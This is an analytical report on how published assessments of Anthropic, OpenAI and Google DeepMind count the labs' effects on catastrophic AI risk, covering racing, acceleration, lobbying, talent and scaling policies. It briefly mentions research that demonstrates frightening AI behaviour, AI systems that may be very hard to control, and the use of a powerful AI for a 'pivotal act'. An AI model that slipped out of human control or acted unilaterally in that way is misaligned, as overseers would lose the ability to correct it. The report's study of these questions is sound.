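# Which effects on AI risk do published assessments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind count, and which do they leave out?

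## What is an effect channel, and what counts as an assessment of a lab?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general AI systems. All three have expressed concern that such systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that ends humanity, though Google DeepMind has expressed somewhat less concern than the others. All three still build them. People who might work for a lab, fund it, regulate it or campaign against it therefore ask whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely. The published answers differ a good deal, partly because their authors counted different things.

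Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. It later set up a company, took Microsoft as a partner and released ChatGPT. Seven OpenAI staff left in 2021 to start Anthropic. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact work, connects their departure with differences over safety. Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher, is Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela is its president.

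### The thirteen channels

An effect channel is one route by which a lab's existence or conduct raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for example, that a third bus company opens in a town that has two. The new company will have accidents of its own. Its rivals may drive faster to keep their passengers, or they may copy its better brakes. It may also hire away the mechanics who kept the school buses safe. Each of these is a separate way the new company affects how many people are hurt on the town's roads, and someone who counts only its own accidents will miss most of them.

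For an AI lab, thirteen such routes cover most of what assessors discuss. Several concern the pace and spread of the technology. *Acceleration* means that the lab's own research and products bring powerful AI sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies add to it, including those in sales and fundraising. *Race pressure* means that competitors move faster or test less because the lab is in the market. *Diffusion* is the spread of the lab's techniques to other developers through papers, leaks, staff moves or the copying of a model's outputs. *Own-system risk* is harm that begins with the lab's own models, whether the models cause it themselves, a customer misuses them or a thief takes them.

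Labs also do things meant to make AI less dangerous. *Safety research* is work the lab does or supports that makes AI systems safer. A lab affects *industry norms* when other developers copy its practices, for better or worse. The usual example is Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models require. 80,000 Hours believes that it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced comparable policies within the following year. *Policy influence* is the lab's effect on laws and government decisions through lobbying, testimony or evidence. *Protective use* is outsiders' use of the lab's models for defence, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does, or for their own safety research.

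*Talent* is the lab's effect on where able people work, including those who leave to found other companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so any account of OpenAI should count Anthropic's founding here. *Capital* covers the money the lab draws into AI and the wealth that its investors and staff gain and then spend or give away. *State and military use* covers the capabilities that governments and armed forces gain from the lab's systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all gradually reversed their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026.

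The remaining two channels work through opinion. *Public beliefs and trust* covers how the lab's words, products and reputation change what outsiders believe about AI risk or about the lab. A hire can also affect these beliefs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left a grant-making foundation for Anthropic in 2025, worried that his move would signal more approval of the company than he felt. *Critics' independence* is reduced when jobs, equity and social ties make people less willing to criticise the lab. The crudest pressure is contractual. Until May 2024, 80,000 Hours recounts, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company or even acknowledge that the agreements existed. The ordinary pressures are milder and much harder to document.

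Most of these channels can either increase or reduce risk. Acceleration, for example, seems harmful but could also have a benefit. If the world's computing power keeps growing while AI research slows down, a later breakthrough will have far more hardware to run on, and events may then move faster than they would have after an earlier breakthrough. This is usually called a hardware overhang. On this view, some acceleration now makes later progress more gradual. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive.

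One piece of work can also affect AI risk through several channels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour, has made models easier to control. It has arguably also sped up the whole field, since a model that does what people want is a better product. An assessment that counts the method only as safety research leaves out this second effect.

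### Ledgers and scorecards

Two kinds of document count as an assessment of a lab. In a ledger, the author lists several effect channels and judges whether each one raises or lowers risk. A scorecard grades a company's conduct against criteria, without estimating the company's effect on the world. In the bus town, a resident who compares the number of people hurt with and without the third company is keeping a ledger, while an inspector who checks brakes and drivers' hours is filling in a scorecard.

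The inspector can correctly rank a company first even if its arrival increases the town's injuries, or last even if its arrival reduces them. Suppose that before the third company opens, the other two each injure ten people a year, for a total of 20. The newcomer is careful and injures only two, but its rivals speed up to keep their passengers, and each now injures 13. The inspector ranks the newcomer first, although the town's total has risen to 28. Now suppose instead that the newcomer is careless and injures 12, but has invented a better brake and lets anyone copy it, so each rival injures only three. The inspector ranks the newcomer last, although the total has fallen to 18.

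A frontier lab with the best safety practices of its time might still raise the total risk if its success drew in investment and pushed less careful rivals to release sooner. A lab with poor practices might lower the risk by holding back a worse one, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, these companies compete for limited computing power, staff and investment. Grades for conduct can't establish whether any real lab does either of these things, because that depends on the lab's effects.

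An assessment of the difference a lab makes needs a baseline, a world to compare with the actual one. The obvious choice is a world in which the lab does not exist. Carlsmith imagines today's AI landscape with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the version without it. He also writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, human extinction or disempowerment. The two judgements are consistent because in his baseline other companies are building the same technology anyway. Anthropic would look very different compared with a world in which nobody builds the technology, and Carlsmith says that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence given what we know now.

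Other baselines suit other decisions. If a lab closed tomorrow, its published methods would remain in use and its former staff would go to work elsewhere, so closing it would not simply undo the effect of founding it. For someone with a job offer, the relevant alternative is that the next candidate takes the job. 80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that the next candidate would do the same work anyway, because an offer is some evidence that the person would do it better and the high pay suggests that talent is scarce. For a foundation, the alternative is a world without the grant. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and Carlsmith makes this point when he denies that Anthropic's net effect settles whether he should work there.

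Scorecards are attractive mainly because they grade conduct, which leaves a public record, whereas nobody can observe the baseline needed to measure a lab's effects. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any score they doubt. No ledger of a lab's effects offers anything similar. But inferring risk from a grade requires an extra premise. Stelling and colleagues say safety could improve substantially if typical companies adopted the best provisions of their peers, and they state openly that this assumes the quality of a framework correlates with risk reduction. That assumption seems reasonable for risk from a lab's own systems, but it helps little with race pressure or capital,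 where any harm happens at other organizations.

A company can rank first in an assessment and still do poorly by that assessment's own standards. The Future of Life Institute convened seven experts to grade nine companies on how responsibly they develop and deploy AI, and Anthropic came first with a C+. The same experts gave it a D+ for existential safety, meaning its preparation for extreme risks from future systems. A low grade can also be misleading. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices but thin documentation may score below one with weak practices and thorough documentation.

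### The eleven documents and the four codes

This report compares eleven documents written between 2017 and 2026. Four are about Anthropic as a company. The forum author Raemon wrote a 2025 post on its strategy and a comment listing his cruxes, the points his judgement depends on. Another forum author, Remmelt, published *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* in September 2025. Mikhail Samin wrote a post on the company's governance, and Carlsmith's 2025 post explains his decision to work there.

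Two more deal with working at the labs in general. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Remmelt, 2024) argues that a safety researcher who joins any of the three companies does harm in expectation. The 80,000 Hours review, last substantially revised in August 2024, concludes more cautiously that "it's complicated". Another two come from funders. One is the page where the foundation Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the other is a set of 2025 comments by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

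The other three are scorecards: the paper by Stelling and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026, and Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch, which he last updated in September 2025.

These eleven documents were chosen to vary in date, the author's position and the decision at hand, so a count of how many include a given channel describes only these documents, not opinion at large. They are also not fully independent. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving and is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work, and drew on AI Lab Watch for its record of the companies' safety research. When two of the scorecards agree, it may therefore be partly because they rely on the same judgement.

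Each assessment also reflects the labs as they were at the time. When Open Philanthropy made its grant, Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI was still a non-profit that worked mostly on technical research, so some of the thirteen channels barely applied. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Each of the thirteen channels receives one of four codes in each document, 143 codes altogether:

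- *Weighed*: the author names the channel and gives it a direction. When Remmelt writes that a serious look about safety helps labs to recruit capability researchers, lobby politicians and win customers, that is a weighing of public beliefs and trust, on the harmful side.
- *Mentioned*: the author names the channel but gives no direction. A remark that a lab sells to an army, with no view on whether the sale makes catastrophe more likely, would fall here.
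- *Conduct only*: the author grades the matter as behaviour. The Future of Life Institute treats military use this way. Its panel considers which defence work a company takes on and under what safeguards, and does not estimate how the work changes the chance of a catastrophe.
- *Absent*: the author does not bring the channel up. Some authors may have thought a channel too small to mention, or outside their question, and the code cannot tell these cases apart from an oversight.

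The code "weighed" requires only that an assessment state the direction of an effect, not its size, so a single sentence can receive the same code as several pages of argument.

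## Which channels do forum authors list when they weigh Anthropic as a whole?

Of the four authors who assess Anthropic as a company, only Carlsmith thinks it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Remmelt and Mikhail Samin think it raises the risk. Raemon gives no overall verdict, but he thinks Anthropic's strategy fails if AI systems much more capable than people are very hard to control, and he believes they probably are. All four wrote in 2025, before Anthropic replaced its scaling policy in February 2026.

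The table shows whether each author thinks each channel raises or lowers the risk. Raemon's column covers his post and comment, and Samin's covers his post and a shorter note urging Anthropic's staff not to work on making its models more capable.

| Channel | Carlsmith | Raemon | Remmelt | Samin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | raises | raises slightly | raises | raises |
| Race pressure | raises | raises | raises | raises |
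| Own-system risk | raises | raises | raises | conduct only |
| Safety research | lowers | lowers slightly | lowers slightly | lowers |
| Policy influence | lowers | raises | raises | raises |
| Industry norms | lowers | mentioned | raises | mentioned |
| Talent | both | absent | raises | raises |
| Capital | absent | absent | raises | raises |
| Public beliefs and trust | both | raises | raises | raises |
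| Critics' independence | raises | absent | mentioned | conduct only |
| Diffusion | absent | raises slightly | raises | absent |
| State and military use | absent | mentioned | raises | mentioned |
| Protective use | absent | absent | absent | absent |

Remmelt weighs eleven channels, more than anyone else, but ten of them point towards harm, and he says his post is not a balanced analysis. Carlsmith weighs nine, and Raemon and Samin weigh seven each. None of the four discusses outsiders using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to defend themselves or to do their own safety research.

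### Good actions and marginal harms

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, counts three harms from Anthropic: intensifying the race, bringing powerful AI sooner, and taking part in risky development and deployment. He includes only the part of each harm that would not have occurred without the company. He weighs these harms against good actions that frontier companies are unusually able to take and that he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to take. He thinks the good actions outweigh the harms but is less sure of this than he would like to be.

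He doesn't quantify either side of this comparison, but he says technology of the kind Anthropic builds has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, so even a small addition to that risk is a large harm. If the chance is 10% and Anthropic's presence adds half a percentage point to it, the company's good actions have to remove more than half a point before it does any good on balance.

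A footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives examples of these actions. Anthropic can adopt good practices and press the rest of the industry to follow. It can do safety research on frontier models and publish the results, including demonstrations of frightening behaviour. It can argue for the right regulations or for a pause, and tell officials and the public what it knows about the technology. At the right time, it can switch much of its effort to automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on making other AI systems safe. The favourable verdict therefore depends on Anthropic's effects on industry norms, safety research, policy and public beliefs.

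The cheap good actions are a much safer basis for the verdict than the expensive ones, because Anthropic may not take the expensive ones. Publishing a demonstration of bad behaviour costs the company little, but campaigning for a pause or moving most researchers off commercial work could ruin the business. Carlsmith says he is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it crippling its own commercial success. He thinks a time may come when the company should leave the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei if he tried. Another replied that, as far as he knew, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to look after the company's public mission, controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024. But a large enough majority of voting shareholders could perhaps change the trust's structure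 and then dismiss him.

Carlsmith then gives reasons why someone worried about AI safety might refuse to work at Anthropic. The company already employs a large share of the people who work on safety. This concentration may encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to speak against the company and leave other organizations short of staff. Employment may also restrict what he can say in public. He and Anthropic agreed that he needs its approval only for writing about his work there and can otherwise write freely in his own name, though he expects some informal pressure. The people around him or his equity could change his views. His taking the job could also lead outsiders to trust the company more than they should.

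He presents these as objections to taking a job, but they are also effects of the company. If Anthropic makes safety researchers reluctant to criticise it, it does so whether or not one more person joins. He partly accepts this in his footnotes, where he says that the concentration of talent is also an argument that Anthropic might be net negative, and a reason why imagining today's world without Anthropic could mislead. People who imagine that world tend to leave out Anthropic's staff, who would presumably be working somewhere else, perhaps at OpenAI, at non-profits or in government. Whether that world is better or worse depends largely on where they went.

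Readers disagreed about how much a financial stake reduces a warning's credibility. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* wrote that a call for caution may be more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, but doubted that this helps with the general public, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest. On that view, an employee's warning about extinction may sound like advertising, and the public would learn more from someone with no stake in the company.

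Carlsmith rejects the view that safety-minded people should work only on restraining AI development from outside the companies. He argues that restraint buys time for technical safety work, which someone still has to do. He also rejects the argument that Anthropic should stop now because everyone would be better off if everyone stopped. He writes that some competitors intend to go ahead whatever others do, so Anthropic's stopping would not persuade them to stop. He thinks parts of the AI safety community have in the past been too wary of safety work that also speeds up AI, although he sees arguments on both sides.

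He doesn't discuss capital, diffusion, state and military use, or protective use. He names AI-powered authoritarianism as a threat he cares about, but doesn't ask what governments gain from Anthropic's own models. He mentions investment in AI only as a possible influence on his judgement. Leaving out capital matters for his verdict because he counts race pressure as a harm, and a company that attracts billions of dollars may add to that pressure by showing other investors that the business is profitable.

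One reader complained that the post fully justified not working at Anthropic but reached the opposite conclusion. He also thought Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the company, for example by campaigning for an international treaty. Another reader replied that the first reader and Carlsmith simply disagreed about how strong the objections were. The post doesn't estimate the size of any channel, so readers can't tell from the text alone who is right.

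### Shorter timelines and worse ones

Raemon has many complaints about how far people trust Anthropic, but he sets most of them aside to argue with its strategy. As he understands it, Anthropic plans to stay at the frontier so that it has a say when governments decide what to do about AI. It also plans to race to build systems of roughly human ability that can help with safety research on stronger ones, and to encourage Western countries to keep ahead of totalitarian states. Once that lead is secure, it may slow down for a while. He thinks the leadership is reasonably sincere about this plan.

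In his comment, he says Anthropic's work on automating AI research brings powerful AI sooner "at least a little", though not very much, because other companies would carry on without Anthropic. He thinks Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably brought powerful AI a good deal closer. He is angry about that, but says his view of what the company should do now doesn't depend on it.

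On diffusion, Raemon guesses that Anthropic's research reveals fairly little to competitors. His example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He knows of little that Anthropic leaked about them before OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had thoroughly exposed the approach.

Race pressure worries him more. Anthropic is one of perhaps two or three real competitors to OpenAI, so OpenAI has a reason to release products with less testing. He points out that this pressure affects even a company that cares nothing about human extinction. Such a company still has reason to delay a release, because it doesn't want to sell an insecure or broken product, but a close competitor makes it more willing to take that risk.

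Raemon also distinguishes shorter timelines from worse ones. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in 2030 with or without Anthropic. The company's public talk of gaining a lasting advantage through self-improving AI could still persuade more companies and governments to race for the same thing, so that the world reaches 2030 with more racers who trust each other less. He finds this effect more plausible than a change in the date, and an assessment that considers only acceleration would miss it.

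On the risk from Anthropic's own systems, Raemon believes the company would stop at some level of danger. He is less confident that it would stop earlier, when a training run might be dangerous and a totalitarian rival is still training its own models. Anthropic would also have to find safe work for all its capability researchers, which he expects to be awkward.

Any large benefit in his account depends on what Anthropic does with a powerful system it can control. He argues that someone else will eventually build a reckless one, so the gains last only if the first system helps prevent that. People in this debate call an action that ends the danger a "pivotal act". An example would be using AI to invent a technology that makes people much smarter, so that they can handle the harder problem later. Anthropic's own use of its system for such an act is the only effect on his list that none of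 the coding scheme's thirteen channels quite covers, since "protective use" means use by outsiders.

Raemon thinks that whether Anthropic could manage this safely depends on how hard it is to align systems far beyond human ability, meaning to make them reliably pursue what people intend. He thinks the task needs extremely precise reasoning about abstract concepts, and that Anthropic's research culture, which favours quick experiments, is badly suited to it. He sees at least a 60% chance that the problem is really hard. He says even a 15% chance that it requires a pause of 10 to 30 years would make the company's present racing look crazy. An Anthropic employee agreed with him that 15% would be enough to matter, but put the chance at about 5%.

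Another commenter also said about 5%, but added that a rise to 50% would hardly change his strategy. He cared more about getting the risk down from 40% to 20% than about reaching an acceptable level. His point is about which pauses a company can make more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-used year of delay cuts the risk from 40% to 20%, and a 20-year pause cuts it to 5%. A company that makes the one-year pause ten percentage points more likely lowers the expected risk by two percentage points. If it instead makes the 20-year pause two points more likely, it lowers the expected risk by only 0.7 points. The company should then work for the short pause, even though everyone would be safer with the long one.

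Raemon's cruxes therefore depend more on one technical estimate than on how many channels he counts. He mentions industry norms and state use as parts of Anthropic's strategy without saying whether either one by itself raises or lowers risk. He doesn't discuss talent, capital or critics' independence as effects. That is natural in a post about whether a plan would work, but it means his comment isn't a full account of the company's influence.

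### What one release does to a competitor

After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, one forum author argued that "bad for race dynamics" lumped together several mechanisms. He asked what OpenAI would cut if it responded by releasing its next model three months earlier. It could shorten the main training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, the safety tests or the product tests. He thought OpenAI was unlikely to cut either kind of training, because it would need a model better than Claude 3. Cutting safety testing seemed more plausible. He thought this would do little harm with the next model but could set a bad precedent for a later, more dangerous one.

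A second mechanism was a shift of resources from safety to capabilities. He doubted that OpenAI could usefully reassign its existing safety staff, who had different skills and motives, but it might give them less of its future computing power and hire fewer people to join them. A third was diffusion, since competitors who see what a product can do may work out how its maker did it, or at least learn which line of research isn't a dead end. He guessed that at worst this would bring powerful AI three months closer.

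Among the benefits, he counted Anthropic's influence on norms, since he thought its position near the frontier had led OpenAI to put more resources into safety. He also expected Anthropic to spend some of the money from a successful product on safety research and testing. He concluded that the release was probably not net negative. But he acknowledged that these benefits depend on Anthropic doing the right kind of safety work, and that otherwise its influence would give everyone false confidence.

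This question is much narrower than whether Anthropic should exist, so the reasoning was easier to check. A reader can at least ask OpenAI's staff whether they shortened their tests after Claude 3, but nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. The limitation is that a hundred releases over several years may change how the whole industry behaves, even if any one of them has almost no effect.

Another forum commenter listed only four effects and reached a harsher view. He wrote that an ideal Anthropic would make substantial progress on safety, lead people to take the risk more seriously, support regulation and avoid speeding up the race. He thought the real one had made a little progress on the first and done the opposite of the other three. He accepted that Anthropic could hardly stay in business without pushing the frontier of capabilities, so he asked it to justify each advance by making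 progress on the first three goals. A second commenter doubted in reply that Anthropic has to push the frontier at all, suggesting that a model that was 25% worse might be almost as profitable and that the company could also compete by making its products pleasant to use. The second commenter gave no evidence for this guess, but it challenges an assumption in the defence of the Claude 3 release, that Anthropic needs the best models to influence anyone.

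### Acceleration before and after the founding

Remmelt thinks acceleration outweighs everything else. He says the researchers around Amodei first rapidly scaled up OpenAI's language models, then founded Anthropic, which claimed to put safety first and competed on capabilities. In his view, each of these steps brought powerful AI so much closer that nothing the researchers did later could make up for it.

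The evidence for the first is fairly detailed, and much of it comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Some colleagues wanted to scale up the models gradually, but he insisted on training GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when people considered a few dozen chips large-scale. His group also published papers describing how performance improves with size, which Remmelt compares to handing competitors a recipe. After GPT-3, DeepMind moved more resources into language models. Remmelt guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he holds Amodei's group responsible for much of that.

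All of that happened before Anthropic existed. It is good evidence of how Anthropic's founders behave when safety and speed conflict, but acceleration by OpenAI's models is an effect of OpenAI, and attributing it to Anthropic as well counts it twice. Raemon accepts much the same history but leaves it out when he asks what Anthropic should do now.

Remmelt has weaker evidence about the founding itself. He lists three products that did something ChatGPT didn't. In July 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers preferred. In October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that operates a computer's browser, though the agent worked poorly. Remmelt concedes that none was a major advance on the state of the art. They show that Anthropic competed on capabilities, but not that it brought powerful AI so much closer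 that no later good could compensate.

His other entries are more specific than his headline. On capital, he argues that a demonstration of an improved GPT-2 helped win over Bill Gates and secure Microsoft's first billion dollars for OpenAI. He also cites a leaked memo in which Amodei worried that Gulf state investors could gain "soft power" over Anthropic through the promise of future money. On state and military use, he objects to a $200 million defence contract in 2025 and to a 2024 partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir that gave American defence and intelligence agencies access to Claude. Because these agencies work on classified networks, Anthropic's leaders will know little about what they do with the models.

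Remmelt's entry on industry norms contradicts Carlsmith's. Like 80,000 Hours, Remmelt thinks that Anthropic's scaling policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. But he counts this as a harm, because the policy is weaker than existing safety rules for aircraft or medical devices and helped companies put off stricter rules. He is right if the voluntary policy got in the way of aviation-style rules that governments were about to impose on AI, but if governments were going to do nothing, the policy was an improvement.

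Remmelt makes a similar case about lobbying. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. The company wanted to remove most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote a mildly favourable letter to the governor, who vetoed it. Remmelt records that supporters welcomed the letter, and he calls Amodei's later opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws a major contribution. He still counts policy influence as a harm overall, partly because Amodei later recommended limiting regulation narrowly to transparency.

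Remmelt rejects three defences of the early scaling. He doubts that the progress was inevitable, since Google's leaders and Chinese investors held back until ChatGPT showed there was money to be made. He also doubts that building the models first made them safer, since OpenAI soon sold access to them, or that early scaling reduces the hardware overhang, since demand for chips leads manufacturers to make more of them. The last reply is reasonable but incomplete without a figure for how much extra production the early demand caused, which he doesn't have.

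He deliberately skips the technical safety agendas because he sees no breakthrough that could justify the acceleration and thinks that controlling a fully autonomous general AI is impossible anyway. Anyone who believes this will give safety research almost no value, however good it is. Readers who disagree have no reason to accept his low estimate, and the post describes the research in too little detail for them to make their own.

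Remmelt also admits that he leaves out other positive contributions by Anthropic's staff, which he says feels unfair. He doesn't mention protective use at all. He lists close personal ties between Anthropic's founders and a leading funder without arguing that these ties silenced anyone, so critics' independence counts only as mentioned.

### Broken commitments as evidence

Samin mainly asks whether Anthropic's leaders deserve trust. He reports that at least two early investors came away from talks with Amodei believing the company had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. A third person remembered a 2022 conversation in which the plan was to build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. With Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic announced it was pushing the boundaries of AI. According to one account Samin quotes, employees later said there had never been an explicit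 commitment.

He next lists changes to the scaling policy. Anthropic removed the 2023 version's promise to plan for a pause in scaling and didn't mention the removal in its list of changes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it relaxed its security standard to no longer require protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. He also lists severance agreements that barred some departing staff from criticising Anthropic or revealing that the agreements existed. The company addressed these in July 2024, after an outsider had made them public.

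Carlsmith discusses the same controversies in a footnote and draws milder conclusions. He thinks it would be bad if Anthropic had broken a promise about the frontier, but notes that it once made sacrifices to hold back. He says that benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gave way is different from breaking a promise. He finds it plausible that the changes to the scaling policy were reasonable, but takes them as a reminder of how little voluntary policies can guarantee. He calls the secret agreements bad and says that an Anthropic co-founder's first public comment about them was misleading, though the co-founder has since clarified it.

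The two authors agree about much of the record but differ over how to use it as evidence. A broken promise doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself, but it helps outsiders judge what the company may do later, when keeping a promise would mean stopping a profitable but dangerous project. In Samin's view, the changes all favour racing, which suggests that the leadership will find a reason to drop the next commitment too. This is evidence about the risk from Anthropic's own systems, but he presents the weakened safeguards as failures of conduct and doesn't say how much more likely they make a theft or an accident. He treats the secret agreements and critics' independence the same way.

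Samin comes closest to tracing an effect when he discusses policy influence. He adds that Anthropic asked for nine changes to SB 1047, got five in full and three in part, and still didn't formally endorse the bill. Its final letter had no statement of support in the subject line, so by his account the governor's staff would not have filed it among the letters in favour. He also says that Anthropic's strong opposition made some allied organizations less willing to spend money on the bill. He grants that the letter was better than silence and that most other AI companies behaved much worse. Samin says it is unclear how Anthropic's full support would have affected the chance that the governor signed.

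An AI company employee who had supported SB 1047 disputed a related charge, that Anthropic had privately argued against mandatory scaling policies. He replied that a law requiring every developer to have a scaling policy is quite different from one dictating what the policy must contain, and that he favoured the first. He thought writing the ideas of 2023 into law would have been a serious mistake, because they would soon have been out of date.

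Samin's argument about recruitment connects public beliefs with talent and acceleration. He says Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts people who would refuse to improve the capabilities of models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Dozens of them, he says, do that work at Anthropic because they think it helps to have a careful company at the frontier. If they are wrong about the company, its reputation has led safety-minded people to speed up AI progress. This is plausible, but Samin gives no figures on where these people would otherwise have worked. A survey of staff could test part of the argument by asking them.

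His verdict is stronger in the shorter note, where he says without qualification that Anthropic's presence at the frontier is not net positive and that its participation makes everyone die sooner and with higher probability. In the longer post, he says the company is hugely net negative if the risk is close to his own estimate, which allows for a different verdict if the risk is smaller. He calls some of Anthropic's safety research very useful, mostly because it shows how hard alignment is. He doesn't discuss diffusion or protective use.

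One reply to the shorter note defended Anthropic by comparing spending on AI capabilities and safety. The commenter claimed, without giving a source, that the world spends about $200 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on safety. If a company adds $1 billion to each, capabilities spending grows by 0.5%, while safety spending becomes eleven times as large. But a company that sells frontier models is unlikely to split its budget equally. Another commenter objected that the ratio is irrelevant anyway, because safety research needs a series of insights, each dependent on the last, and more money does little to speed them up.

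A commenter on Samin's longer post sympathised with his frustration but asked for fewer claims with better support, citing his statement that Anthropic is now basically as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Both companies have products, but to support that claim Samin would need to compare, for instance, how much computing power, staff and executive time each gives to commercial work and to safety. The commenter couldn't tell whether he knew such things or had inferred them. Readers also can't check some of his other claims, which rest on sources he keeps anonymous to protect them. Published documents show the changes to the scaling policy, and at least one person bound by a secret agreement has confirmed its terms. Samin has much less evidence for his statements about what the leadership really wants. His prediction that the leadership will abandon its commitments under pressure relies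 on both these statements and the better-supported claims.

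## Are OpenAI and Google DeepMind judged by the same list as Anthropic?

In 2024, more than a year before he wrote about Anthropic alone, Remmelt gave the same reasons against joining any of the three labs. He argued that safety research can't catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argued that safety work overlaps with commercial work, and that studying a dangerous ability can give other researchers the idea of building it. He said competition pulls the labs further towards business, and cited DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. His last reason was that visible safety work improves the labs' reputations.

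Very little of this depends on which lab the researcher joins. Apart from the merger, Remmelt's only evidence specific to Google DeepMind is a second-hand report, which he said he couldn't confirm, that managers were making its safety researchers spend some of their time preparing Gemini, Google's family of models, for release.

A commenter replied that even a safety researcher with no real power could be useful at a lab by keeping track of what it was doing, persuading colleagues over lunch to take the risks more seriously, and blowing the whistle on reckless behaviour. Remmelt said whistleblowing was the crux for him. If employees exposed bad practices, he would have some hope that safety researchers at labs do more good than harm. 80,000 Hours recounts that several senior safety staff left OpenAI in spring 2024 and complained of a lack of support. Outsiders learned something about the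 company from these complaints, but resigning is a much weaker act than handing over evidence, which is what Remmelt had in mind.

80,000 Hours also replied to him, because he had criticised its job board for advertising positions at the labs. It said that a job at a lab, even outside safety, can be the best next step for some people. It took down an advertisement for a prompt engineer and restored the board's links to its career review, after removing them by accident. It referred him to that review rather than answering his four reasons one by one.

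### What changed in the career review

When 80,000 Hours published the review in June 2023, its summary named three advantages of working at a leading lab, including the chance to shape the lab's approach to governance, security and standards. A May 2024 copy, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, has the same line, but the August 2024 rewrite replaced it with high pay and prestige. The rewrite also dropped the difficulty of getting hired from the summary's drawbacks and added acceleration and the effect of money and social ties on a person's judgement.

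The full texts that 80,000 Hours published in 2023 and more recently both cover governance, standards and acceleration, although the summaries alone suggest that it dropped the first two and added the third. In the current text, 80,000 Hours still recommends jobs in information security and in writing a company's safety policies, and still hopes that a responsible company will set an example for others. In 2023, it had already written that it would prefer slower progress, all else equal, and warned that people who join a lab may come to care less about safety simply because their colleagues do.

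80,000 Hours did change part of its argument. Its 2023 review suggested that moving faster could keep less cautious projects out of the field. Remmelt objected that staff at all three labs could use this argument to justify racing one another, and asked whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects. 80,000 Hours now makes the claim only for an unusually responsible company, and adds that the reader would first have to believe such a company exists. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer supports moving faster at all three labs at once.

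80,000 Hours has also become less hopeful about reforming labs from inside. In 2023 it said that good employees could help make a lab's culture more careful. It still says so, but now thinks this probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job at one. It also guessed in 2023 that many of the top labs would lobby for policies that reduce existential risk. It now credits AI companies with helping to bring about a US executive order on safe AI, but warns in a footnote that they are helping to write rules for themselves and their competitors.

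The table gives the direction of each channel in the two documents about labs in general. Remmelt's column includes his replies to comments.

| Channel | Remmelt (2024) | Career review (current text) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | raises | raises |
| Race pressure | raises | both |
| Own-system risk | raises | raises |
| Safety research | raises | lowers |
| Policy influence | raises | lowers |
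| Industry norms | absent | both |
| Talent | raises | both |
| Capital | mentioned | both |
| Public beliefs and trust | raises | both |
| Critics' independence | raises | raises |
| Diffusion | raises | raises |
| State and military use | absent | absent |
| Protective use | absent | absent |

The career review covers eleven channels, as many as Remmelt's later post on Anthropic, and often counts effects in both directions. On capital, for instance, 80,000 Hours says that good products attract investment, which pays for faster research, but also that well-paid employees can give money away. The organization suggests that a company could use early, safe systems to improve information security and study risks. This is close to protective use, but the user is the lab itself, as in Raemon's case for Anthropic, rather than an outsider.

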